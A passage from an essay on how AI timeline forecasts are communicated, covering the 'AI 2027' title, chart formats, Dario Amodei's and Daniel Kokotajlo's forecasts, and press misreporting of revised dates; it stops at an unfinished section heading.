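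Critics thought this would discredit the warning just before people needed it. One veteran AI safety writer later complained that the authors had traded credibility in 2027 for short-term gains "at the expense of more cooperative actors". The complaint is partly that others would be harmed too. If 2027 is uneventful, people may stop listening to anyone who warns about AI, including those who never named a year. Ord wrote in Forethought that he expects some of this to happen, because so many people heard about the scenario and so many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction.

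Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the date more than the authors had expected, partly because of the name AI 2027. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He still thought that many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly.

The reasons for dating the story in AI 2027 to 2027 are better than the reasons for putting the year in the title. A concrete story needs dates, but the chapters already had them. After Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, rewriting the story would have taken a lot of work, but changing the title would have taken an afternoon. The team chose the title separately, with the help of a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his earlier scenario about 2026, and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". His third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", the only one of the three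 that he thinks, in hindsight, would have been better than the title they used. Even for that title, the web address on the survey was superintelligence2027.com. A commenter pointed out that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like, so that title would have been misleading in a different way.

A stronger defence of the title "AI 2027" is that it warns people about an early possibility. If there is a 20% chance that something enormous happens within three years, people should hear about it now, and a title with 2030 in it would make them think they have time. But readers can't tell from the words "AI 2027" that the authors consider this an early case.

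One defender argued that the title hardly matters. If AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will mind a slightly early date, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. This is a reasonable argument for not worrying about which year to choose, but it doesn't rebut the critics, because a title with no year can't go out of date.

Other defenders think a different name would have attracted less attention. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Lifland said the reaction was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Nobody can know how much of that was due to the name. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that also expected AGI around 2027, was widely read without a year in its title.

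On balance the critics are right about the title, but changing it to "AI 2027: An Early Scenario" would have met most of their objection. That version keeps the year, the brevity and most of the urgency, and anyone quoting it in 2028 would have to include the word "early". The original title was not a good choice in April 2025, even though it could still turn out to be accurate, because the authors thought then that it would probably be wrong.

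The group's next title has a similar problem. In the story of *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI Futures Project explained this within a few lines in the announcement, but someone who sees only the two titles could easily conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years, especially if people leave out the words "Plan A".

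### Where to put the caveats

*AI 2027* had plenty of caveats. In the second sentence of the introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and disclosed in a footnote that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Other caveats were in notes that open when a reader clicks on a question such as "Why is it valuable?" Kokotajlo also explained the difference between his most likely year and his median in a newspaper interview, and later said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

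Lifland argued in defence that stronger warnings might have made the authors less credible, and that the first footnote was already fairly prominent. He also mentioned a popular YouTuber who had joked that the authors seemed to be adding caveats everywhere. Some readers missed the caveat that mattered even though others thought there were too many, which suggests that placing it better would have helped more than adding others.

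His worry about credibility is reasonable for vague warnings. It is less convincing for numbers, because readers in the Cambridge experiments lost very little trust when a report gave a numerical range.

The authors put the clarification of November 2025, almost eight months after publication, in the introduction, which is the right place for it. But it describes their medians only as "somewhat longer", which could mean one year or ten. The authors had exact figures, and could have opened with something like this in April:

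> We set this story in 2027 because we think that is the most likely single year for AGI, though we expect it to take longer. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance of AGI by 2028, and Eli Lifland by 2031.

This takes 43 words and no statistical vocabulary. It would also have given reporters the original medians, making them less likely to misreport the group's later changes of view.

Readers can miss a label beside a chart, just as they can miss a footnote. When AI Futures Project put its new model online in December 2025, the website showed results based on Lifland's estimates, and an explanation at the top left of the page named him. The group says the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all implied that the results were Kokotajlo's view. Lifland attributed this to Kokotajlo being better known. The group then switched the default to Kokotajlo's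 estimates, so that the assumption most reporters would make was correct. In general, it is easier to design a page that hasty readers will understand correctly than to get them to read carefully.

Forecasters sometimes publish a misleading chart because it is the one they have ready. Lifland later said that the headline chart for *AI 2027* showed model output because the output was close to the authors' final views and they hadn't had time to make another chart. He accepted that this was perhaps a mistake. A forecaster with a deadline should chart the final view first, because that is the chart people will copy.

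### An early date and a late date

Academics may hope people take a named year as a median, but Ord thinks most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened. He also thinks single years produce some false disagreements. People who worry about AI tend to mention early dates because an early arrival would matter so much, while more conservative commentators say it will more likely take 10 or 20 years than just a few, and Ord's own distribution supports both.

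In the discussion of Ord's essay, a reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions. The reader had been saying that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", which people found vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying instead that leading forecasters can't rule out that it happens before 2030, and think it will probably happen before 2040.

Ord's version is better because each date comes with its own degree of confidence. "Between 2030 and 2040" seems to exclude 2029, while Ord tells people to take an earlier arrival seriously. His version also has no single year for people to remember as a deadline. Its weakness is that "can't rule out" could describe a chance of 1% or 40%. Using figures Ord has published would fix this without making the sentence longer. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years and an even chance of arriving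 by 2038.

The same reader objected to a proposal in that discussion to report three or five percentiles, as American universities do for test scores. The reader thought this would only add to the confusion of more than 90% of people. The person who proposed it had conceded that several numbers are harder to communicate than one.

Test scores are also an imperfect comparison. An applicant has their own score to compare with the university's figures and a strong reason to work out what those figures mean. Most people who read about AGI have neither. A company deciding when to retrain its staff is more like the applicant, and can probably use five percentiles. For everyone else, two dates, each with a probability, are a sensible limit, at least until someone tests that limit.

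### Choosing a chart

A *density curve* shows how probable each date is relative to the others, and peaks at the most likely one. It is the usual way to draw an AI timeline, and it works well for showing how much forecasts overlap. Ord reproduces a 2023 chart of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, with transparent curves for Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Their medians are very different, but the shaded areas under their curves overlap a lot.

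The peak is the most noticeable feature of a single forecast's curve, but in a lopsided forecast most of the probability comes after it. To find the chance of arrival by a given date, the reader has to judge the area under part of the curve, which few people can do by eye. A chart that stops in 2050 also leaves out more than 10% of the probability in Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast.

A *cumulative curve* shows the probability that the event has happened by each date. A reader can find 2030 along the bottom and read off the probability. If the event may never happen, the curve levels off below 100%. But a rising line on a chart about AI looks like AI getting better, and someone who glances at it may mistake 40% for a level of ability.

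In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested how well-educated people, most of whom weren't statisticians, read nine kinds of chart showing an uncertain quantity. No single chart was best for every question. When asked for the average, people shown a density curve tended to give its peak, unless the chart marked the average. Some people who saw only the cumulative curve badly misjudged the average. People who half-remembered some statistics did no better. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended printing both curves, one above the other on the same horizontal scale, with the average marked on each. For AI dates it's better to mark the median, because the average may not exist.

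A *fan chart* shows a quantity over time, with a central line and shaded bands that widen towards the future. The Bank of England has used fan charts for its inflation forecasts since 1996. They suit measures of AI's ability, such as the time horizon, but reading a date from one takes some care. Suppose AI can do four-hour tasks today and a milestone requires about 1,000 hours, which is eight doublings away. The forecaster thinks the time horizon will double at a constant but unknown rate, with a median of 6 months per doubling and an 80% interval from 3 to 12 months. The top edge of the 80% band reaches 1,000 hours in two years, the central line in four and the bottom edge in eight. To find the 80% interval for the date, the reader has to look across the chart at 1,000 hours and realise that the *top* edge gives the *earliest* date. Ward staff in the nurse-scheduling test mostly looked for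 the peak of a band when they needed its width, so many readers would probably get this wrong. A forecaster who uses a fan chart should print the three dates on it.

A *quantile dot plot* divides the probability into equal parts and draws each as a dot, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas. Here is Kokotajlo's January 2026 distribution as 25 dots, each worth 4%. Rounding to whole dots changes each figure by at most one percentage point.

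| When AI matches top experts | Each dot is one of 25 equally likely futures |
|---|---|
| Before late January 2029 | ● ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | ● ● ● |
| Later or never | ● ● ● ● ● ● |

The best evidence for dot plots comes from studies of how people use bus arrival predictions. In 2016 Matthew Kay and colleagues found that people's estimates of when a bus would come varied slightly less with a dot plot than with a density curve. In 2018 Michael Fernandes, Kay and colleagues tested decisions by paying people according to how well they chose when to leave for a bus. People who saw a dot plot with 50 dots earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker could expect, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Cumulative curves did nearly as well, and both did better than a written statement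 of the uncertainty.

People get regular practice at catching buses but not at planning for AGI, so the experiment's results may not carry over to AI forecasts. Still, it is one of the few experiments that measured whether a chart improves decisions, and its results favour the two formats that AI forecasters use less often than the density curve. One drawback of dots is that readers could take 25 of them for the opinions of 25 experts, because each dot in the US Federal Reserve's well-known dot plot of interest rates is one official's forecast. The heading of the table above is meant to prevent that misreading.

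A dot plot is probably the best choice for most readers. Planners will get more from a cumulative curve with labels at the dates that matter to them. A density curve is fine as a second chart for people who want to see the shape of the distribution.

### The hurricane cone

Many Americans see a probability chart several times a year, when the National Hurricane Center publishes the forecast cone for a storm. The center predicts where the middle of the storm will be at set times over the next five days and draws a circle around each position, big enough to have contained two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years. It then joins the circles into a cone that widens with time. The cone shows where the middle of the storm will probably go, but it doesn't show the storm's size, and dangerous wind and flooding often extend well beyond it.

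Kenneth Broad and colleagues studied how people in Florida understood the cone in 2004, when several hurricanes struck the state. Some thought they were safe because they were outside it. Others paid attention only to the line down the middle. The line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore well to the south. The landfall was inside the cone, yet it surprised many people who lived there.

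In 2017 experiments, Lace Padilla and colleagues compared the cone with a chart of many separate possible tracks. People who saw the cone tended to misread its widening shape as a sign that the storm itself would grow. People who saw the separate tracks mostly avoided this mistake, but they gave too much weight to a single track if it ran through the place they were asked about.

In August 2024 the center began testing a revised graphic that also colours inland areas under a storm watch or warning. The older one marked watches and warnings only along the coast. In 2025 the center added diagonal stripes for places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. People had been misreading the cone as showing whether they were in danger, so the center put that information on the same map.

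AI forecasters can expect readers to make similar mistakes. If a chart has a shaded band for the 80% interval, some readers will treat its edges as the limits of what is possible. Readers may also focus on the median line, as people in Florida focused on the line to Tampa. The center's remedy would work here too. If most readers want to know whether AGI will arrive before they finish a degree or before the next election, the forecaster can print the probability of each on the chart.

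### Completing Dario Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and his forecasts are among the most quoted in the field. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The next month, in a statement about an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said it expected AI systems to resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people, "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

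The second statement has an early date and a late one, as Ord recommends, but a news headline soon left out the late one. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns*, a republished news article, appeared under a headline that AI "will match 'country of geniuses' by 2026". A year later, in January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be "considerably further out". Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Amodei, it "will arrive within the next two years".

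The journalists are responsible for turning "possibly" and "could" into "will", but others were more careful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei's condition that the exponential trend in AI has to continue, "which is not certain". Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as believing that "we could have" such models in one to two years. Amodei also made the mistake easy to make, because he put the later date in brackets in the first case and in an "although" clause in the second, and people cut those parts. He could have joined the two dates in a phrase that needs both, such as "some time between 2026 and 2030".

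Even someone who quotes the 2025 statements in full will find a lot missing from them.

- "Most likely" could mean that 2026–2027 has more than a 50% chance, or only that it is more likely than any other two years. Someone who gives 95% to the five years from 2026 to 2030, spread almost evenly with a slight lean towards the first two, gives those two about 40%.
- "Possibly" is compatible with almost any probability. "Almost certainly" could mean 90% or 99%, and the chance of a later arrival is ten times as high in the first case.
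- "By 2026 or 2027" could mean the start of 2026, the end of 2027 or any time between.
- The milestone has no test. AI might be smarter than almost all humans at almost all things without being much like a country, and it isn't clear whether a system counts before the public can use it.
- Neither sentence gives the conditions, such as whether a war or a new law would excuse a miss.
- Amodei wrote the January forecast under his own name, but the February statement uses "we", which could refer to him, his staff or the company's official position.

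These gaps matter to anyone who wants to disagree with him. Suppose two people both mean 95% by "almost certainly" and the end of the year when they name a year. The first gives a 25% chance by the end of 2027, and the second gives 75%. Both could sincerely have written the February sentence. But if each spreads the probability evenly within each period, the first person's median is in January 2029 and the second's is in January 2027.

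Of the details a forecast can leave out, the test for whether it came true is probably the hardest for a reader to supply. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write its own definition of powerful AI before it could estimate the chance that Anthropic's predictions would come true. It put that chance at about 6% by early 2027, but Anthropic could reply that it had meant something else by powerful AI.

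Amodei ran into this problem with a more precise forecast. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. As he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, people thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He distinguished several stages between those two claims, such as AI doing 90% of everything that engineers currently do, including testing and writing memos. A forecaster whose milestone could be mistaken for others should name the most similar one and say that it isn't the forecast.

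A complete version of Amodei's 2025 forecast would need numbers that only he can supply, so they are left blank here:

> As of [date], I think there is an [A]% chance that at least one AI system will pass [named test] by 31 December 2027, and a [B]% chance by 31 December 2030. I think there is a [C]% chance that no system will pass it before 2050. Systems that only their developers can use [do/do not] count. I [have/have not] allowed for wars, new laws and chip shortages. This is [my own view/Anthropic's view].

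The number in blank A can't be higher than the number in B, and B and C can't add up to more than 100. The statement is much longer than the original, but a speaker can use the first sentence alone and publish the rest beside it.

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He explained the other 10% more clearly than most forecasters do. About half was for disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The rest was for the chance that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

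That figure also helps interpret "almost certainly". An event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2036, so if Amodei meant the same milestone both times and hadn't changed his mind in between, "almost certainly" meant at most 90%. This is plausible, since he told Patel that 90% is "about as certain as you can be", but many readers of the 2025 statement would have guessed a higher number.

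### Rewriting Kokotajlo's distribution

Kokotajlo published much more than Amodei did, so his January 2026 forecast can be rewritten without any blanks. A headline has room for one probability and one date:

> AI has a 50% chance of matching top experts before 2031, forecaster says

The 50% makes 2031 hard to mistake for a deadline, because it means the event may well not have happened by then. "Before 2031" is clearer than "by 2030", which could mean the start or the end of the year. The most likely year, 2028, would make a more exciting headline, but Kokotajlo thought AI would probably take longer than that.

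A sentence in the article can add an early date, a late one and the forecaster's name:

> In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, gave AI a 28% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by January 2029 and a 50% chance of doing so by the end of 2030. He put the chance that it takes until after January 2037 or never happens at 24%.

The month has to stay in, even if it takes a few more words, because by April Kokotajlo and colleagues had already reported that his median for the automated coder was more than a year earlier.

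A policymaker needs to know what the numbers mean for a plan. The note below measures time in presidential terms and gives probabilities as a number of possible futures out of 100, which makes it harder to confuse a chance with an amount. It also has to mention that the forecast doesn't make clear what it assumes about government action.

> In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In 28 of 100 possible futures, this happens before the next president takes office in January 2029; in 35, during the next term; in 13, during the term after that; and in 24, later or never. A programme that takes until January 2033 to have any effect would be too late in 63 of these futures. An emergency measure that is useful only if such AI arrives by January 2029 would be unnecessary in 72. These figures are one person's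 judgement, and it isn't clear whether they allow for governments slowing AI down. He has revised his forecasts since January, so it's worth asking for the current figures before deciding anything.

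## Reporting a changed forecast

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The article, reprinted in the *Irish Examiner* as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as "the new horizon" for superintelligence. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in *AI 2027*, so the forecast seemed to have moved back by seven years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back by two to three years.

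### Comparing like with like

AI Futures Project published a correction that month and listed the errors by publication. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the group's old most likely year with a run of its new model at median parameters, and had implied that this run was Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. Both mistakes made the delay look longer, because the most likely year in a lopsided forecast comes early and Lifland's dates are later than Kokotajlo's. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had also implied that the group used to be confident about 2027, which made an ordinary revision look like the withdrawal of a failed prediction.

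The table shows the newspaper's comparison alongside three in which the person, milestone and statistic stay the same. The changes in the medians are approximate because the April 2025 records give only a year.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
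| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3 to 4 years |
| Superintelligence, as the *Guardian* compared it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

A reporter who compared Kokotajlo's old median with his new most likely year would have found 2028 for both and could have reported that his forecast had not changed.

The group accepted part of the blame, saying the mistaken comparison was easy to make because it hadn't given its new most likely year or its old medians much prominence. In January, a reporter had two numbers readily available, the old year in the title and a new number on the model's website. The article said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication. But it didn't give the old median, so readers couldn't work out how much the forecast had actually changed.

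The article had other problems that the correction didn't list. Its headline was about the "possible destruction of humanity", though the reporter noted further down that the new forecast contained no date for that. The reporter also presented the new dates alongside experts' views that AI's uneven performance and the inertia of the real world were making people more cautious. But when AI Futures Project announced the model, it said its dates had moved mainly because it had improved its modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less because of new evidence. Readers would have concluded that AI was disappointing people, when the forecasters had mostly decided that their old model was too optimistic.

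Much of the change was also months old. In August 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median to the end of 2029, and by November Lifland had moved his to 2035. When forecasters revise in small steps and then publish a large new model, the press is likely to treat all the steps as one event, so it helps to date each step.

Asking for corrections achieved little. AI Futures Project says it emailed every publication, and the only one to reply denied that anything was wrong. A commenter advised writing directly to the journalists and their editors instead of to a general address.

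A reader had warned the group in 2025 that people would treat any later date as backing out of the prediction, and had suggested the wording "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027". By January the median had moved too far to call "nearly unchanged", but the suggested wording puts the old and new values side by side, which the reporters lacked.

### Earlier again in 2026

The dates then moved the other way.

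| Published | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the April update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and listed their reasons. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and the latest models were continuing the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought that AI's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

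Kokotajlo's two new estimates can explain roughly the whole shift. In January, late 2029 was about 47 months away, or 8.5 doublings of 5.5 months each. Cutting the required time horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings. The remaining seven, at 4 months each, take 28 months and end in the spring of 2028, close to his new median. This calculation leaves out most of what the group's model includes, such as AI speeding up its own development.

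Each estimate's contribution is harder to determine because it depends on the order of the calculation. If the faster doubling comes first, it accounts for 13 of the 19 months and the lower requirement for 6. If the lower requirement comes first, it accounts for 9 months and the faster doubling for 10. Forecasters who publish such a breakdown should state the order they used, or give both results if the difference matters.

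Kokotajlo kept the milestone the same but lowered his estimate of the score on METR's tasks that would correspond to it. A reader who sees "from three years to one" could easily suspect him of making the milestone easier, so an update should explain which of the two changed.

In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter. That description fits Lifland's forecast, in which the expected wait fell by about an eighth. But Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028, which was less than two years away, to November 2027, cutting the wait by a third. The forecasters' ranges also differed a lot. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10th percentile of January 2027, but Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Halstead's was January 2050.

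A small net change can also hide larger ones that cancel out. The same update added the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from new research, which slows the later stages. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves, which speeds them up. Halstead published a forecast for the first time, and adding a member can move a group's average even if nobody has changed their mind.

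### The November headline

The update of 10 November 2026 was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the claim in its text was weaker. Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would more likely than not arrive in 2027, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

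"Will happen" is too strong for these numbers. If the chance is 60%, the title has a 40% chance of being wrong even if nobody slows AI down. Most of the paper's simple extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, but one, based on researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028.

"After All" is also misleading. In April 2025, none of *AI 2027*'s authors put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 50%. The November forecast is for a harder milestone in the same year, so it predicts considerably faster progress than the earlier forecast it seems to return to.

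The authors had some excuse, since they wanted to publish quickly and warned at the top that the modelling might contain errors. But ten months earlier they had complained that newspapers made them sound confident about 2027, and now their own title did the same. A qualified title, such as "AI Will Probably Automate AI Research in 2027 Unless Someone Slows It Down", would have been only two words longer.

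The text explained the change better. It named the main cause, a METR report which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Under the group's model, such a speed-up had been very unlikely so soon. For comparison with the new forecast, the text also reported that in August Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest dates, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

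### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli summarised the update as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. This fits the title but summarises the probabilities poorly. His objections to the evidence matter more than his wording.

One objection applies only to top-expert-dominating AI. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI research could be automated, but think that reaching expert level in other fields will require data that is slow to collect. The METR report covers only how far AI is automating AI research at one company, so it shouldn't change their minds. This is a good objection, and it fits the group's figures, which are lower for top-expert-dominating AI than for the superhuman AI researcher.

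His other objections concern how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. The company may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks the company would be foolish not to increase computing power for experiments, because more productive researchers can make better use of it.

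He also doubts the reported speed-ups from AI among Anthropic's staff, which reached 12-fold in informal polls in October. He had used a lower figure, 7-fold, in an earlier article, but then worked out that, on the same model, a company with that speed-up would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

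The 98% figure is a strong reason to distrust the polls, but the 1.3 figure is probably too low. OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers leave out GPT-5.2's own contribution. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be slightly larger than this survey implies.

His remaining evidence is that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with its rivals'. He had assumed that the rivals' better internal AI would keep them ahead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, so this is weaker evidence than his other points.

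Tadepalli was also revising his own view. He opened by saying he had largely endorsed METR's findings before, then explained why he had changed his mind, but he didn't give a probability. "I don't think this is likely" could naturally describe a 35% chance, which is the bottom of the group's range for top-expert-dominating AI. He may disagree with some members of the group by 30 percentage points and with others hardly at all.

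Mowshowitz had a different complaint about the November revisions. He thought many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months about their own pace. If he is right, new evidence explains only part of the change, because some of the evidence was already public. A forecaster who underweighted the earlier reports should say so, so that readers can judge how quickly the forecaster reacts to news.

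### What "no deliberate slowdown" leaves out

The condition in the November update matters more as slowdowns become a realistic possibility. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Amodei had announced a delay in training. A reader might wonder whether the delay had already made the group's forecast obsolete.

The group itself estimated that it had not. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model to calculate that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model slightly underestimated the delay, but readers who add six weeks to the forecast would still be adding far too much.

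Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimates differ because they concern successively later milestones, and the delay grows from one to the next.

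Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait gains only about four months because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Larger measures would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

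The group doesn't say in the update's summary how long a delay must be to count as "substantial", though three days clearly wouldn't and a year clearly would. In August it had described its forecasts as conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which strictly excludes even a three-day delay. Forecasters could avoid this ambiguity by stating a maximum delay, for example "assuming that deliberate measures delay this milestone by less than a month in total".

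The August wording added a new condition, so any author who had been allowing for government action would have had to move their dates earlier, even without learning anything new about AI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains the condition but doesn't estimate how much it moved anyone's date.

The group chose a conditional forecast because it thought this was more informative than guessing how much governments and companies would slow things down. That is the right choice for a government deciding whether to act, because a forecast that already assumed its intervention would make intervening look less urgent. But someone choosing a degree or planning a research programme will be affected by whatever governments do, and needs a forecast that takes it into account.

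In December 2026, Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* revised the November forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) to include deliberate delays. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, had estimated the chances of delays of various lengths, including a 19% chance of a year or more. Adding these delays moved the medians seven to nine months later. The panel's median delay was only about four months, but its mean was about eight because there is a small chance of a very long delay.

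This adjustment is rough. Oscar assumed that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI arrives early or late, and the panel's estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%. Still, most people will skip the condition that no slowdown happens, and seven to nine months is a lot to miss. If AI Futures Project started including slowdowns, its dates would move later by about that much, and newspapers could truthfully report another delay.

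### Saying why a date moved

The dates in these updates moved for several reasons, and readers should respond to each differently. New evidence, such as METR's report, is a reason to reconsider their own forecasts. A better method, such as the December 2025 model, mainly shows that the old forecast was worse than it looked. A date that moved because of a new condition or definition need not change anyone's beliefs.

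Differences in definition are easy to miss when milestones have similar names. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and in January 2026 his median for an automated coder was early 2032. The automated coder is the somewhat easier milestone, so his forecast for coding had moved later by a little more than the gap between the two dates. Mowshowitz lists six endpoints that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the development of a particular AI system to the death of everyone on Earth.

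Dates also move just because time passes. In the running example of a forecaster with a median of 5 years and σ = 1, a year without the event moves the median date about four months later, even if the forecaster learns nothing else, because the earliest dates have been ruled out.

A forecaster can separate the causes of a changed forecast by varying one thing at a time. Running the old model on the new data shows how much of the change came from the evidence, and then running the new model on the same data shows how much came from the method. If the definition or condition has also changed, the forecaster can give the new date under both the old and new versions. Someone who forecasts by judgement can do this only roughly, but it is still useful to say that "about half of this is the new model".

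A change in a forecaster's reasoning is worth reporting even when the date hasn't moved. One reader of the January correction told AI Futures Project that where its authors now disagreed with their past views would be more interesting than how their dates had changed. The reader's own median had stayed around 2032 or 2033 through 2025, perhaps moving a year earlier, but the reader had come to think some kinds of AGI were more likely in 2026 and 2027 and others were less likely before 2030.

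A probability by a fixed date often shows a revision more clearly than a median does. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's probability of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 was at least 10% and below 27%, because his 10th percentile fell in 2027 and he gave 27% for the end of 2028. In November it was at least 35%, the bottom of the group's range. The person, milestone and deadline are the same, but it isn't clear whether the January figure allowed for a slowdown.

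### A revision notice

A revision notice should keep the milestone, the statistic and the person the same, and give the old value, the new value and the reason:

> In [month], [name]'s [median/chance by a fixed date] for [milestone] was [old value], and it is now [new value]. About [A] of the change comes from new evidence ([what]) and about [B] from a change of method ([what]). The definition and the assumption about slowdowns [have not changed/have changed, and under the old ones the new value would be C].

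A group reporting a changed forecast should give each member a separate line, or at least compare only the members who contributed to both forecasts.

The notice should be at the top of the new forecast, and a dated link to it should be at the top of the old one. AI Futures Project now does the second part well. Its January correction opens with a note that the group has since published its views as of April. The group also drew the old and new curves on the same chart in its April and August updates. It tentatively plans an update every quarter, which should help because when a forecaster reports only large changes, every report becomes news.

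In January 2026 the notice for Kokotajlo could have read:

> In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks was 2028. His median is now December 2030, and his most likely year has moved from 2027 to 2028. Improvements to our model of how AI speeds up AI research have changed our views more than new evidence has.

It has no sentence about slowdowns because the authors hadn't yet agreed on what they were assuming. If they had tried to fill in that part of the template, they would have seen the problem seven months before they fixed it.

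The November notice can include the condition:

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. In August he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

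## Checking the forecast against events

In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave AI a 28% chance of matching top human experts by January 2029. Suppose a second forecaster said 80%, and AI has not matched them by that date. Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 72% chance and the second forecaster gave it 20%, so the outcome favours Kokotajlo's forecast by 0.72 to 0.20, or 3.6 to 1. This is called the *likelihood ratio*. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour Kokotajlo's by 78% to 22%. If AI does match top experts by then, the ratio is 0.80 to 0.28, or about 2.9 to 1, in the second forecaster's favour.

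Neither outcome refutes either forecast. The rival can fairly point out that a one-in-five chance often comes up, but this defence weakens with each miss because likelihood ratios from unrelated questions multiply. Five misses in a row by the rival at these odds would favour Kokotajlo by about 600 to 1.

### Two scores

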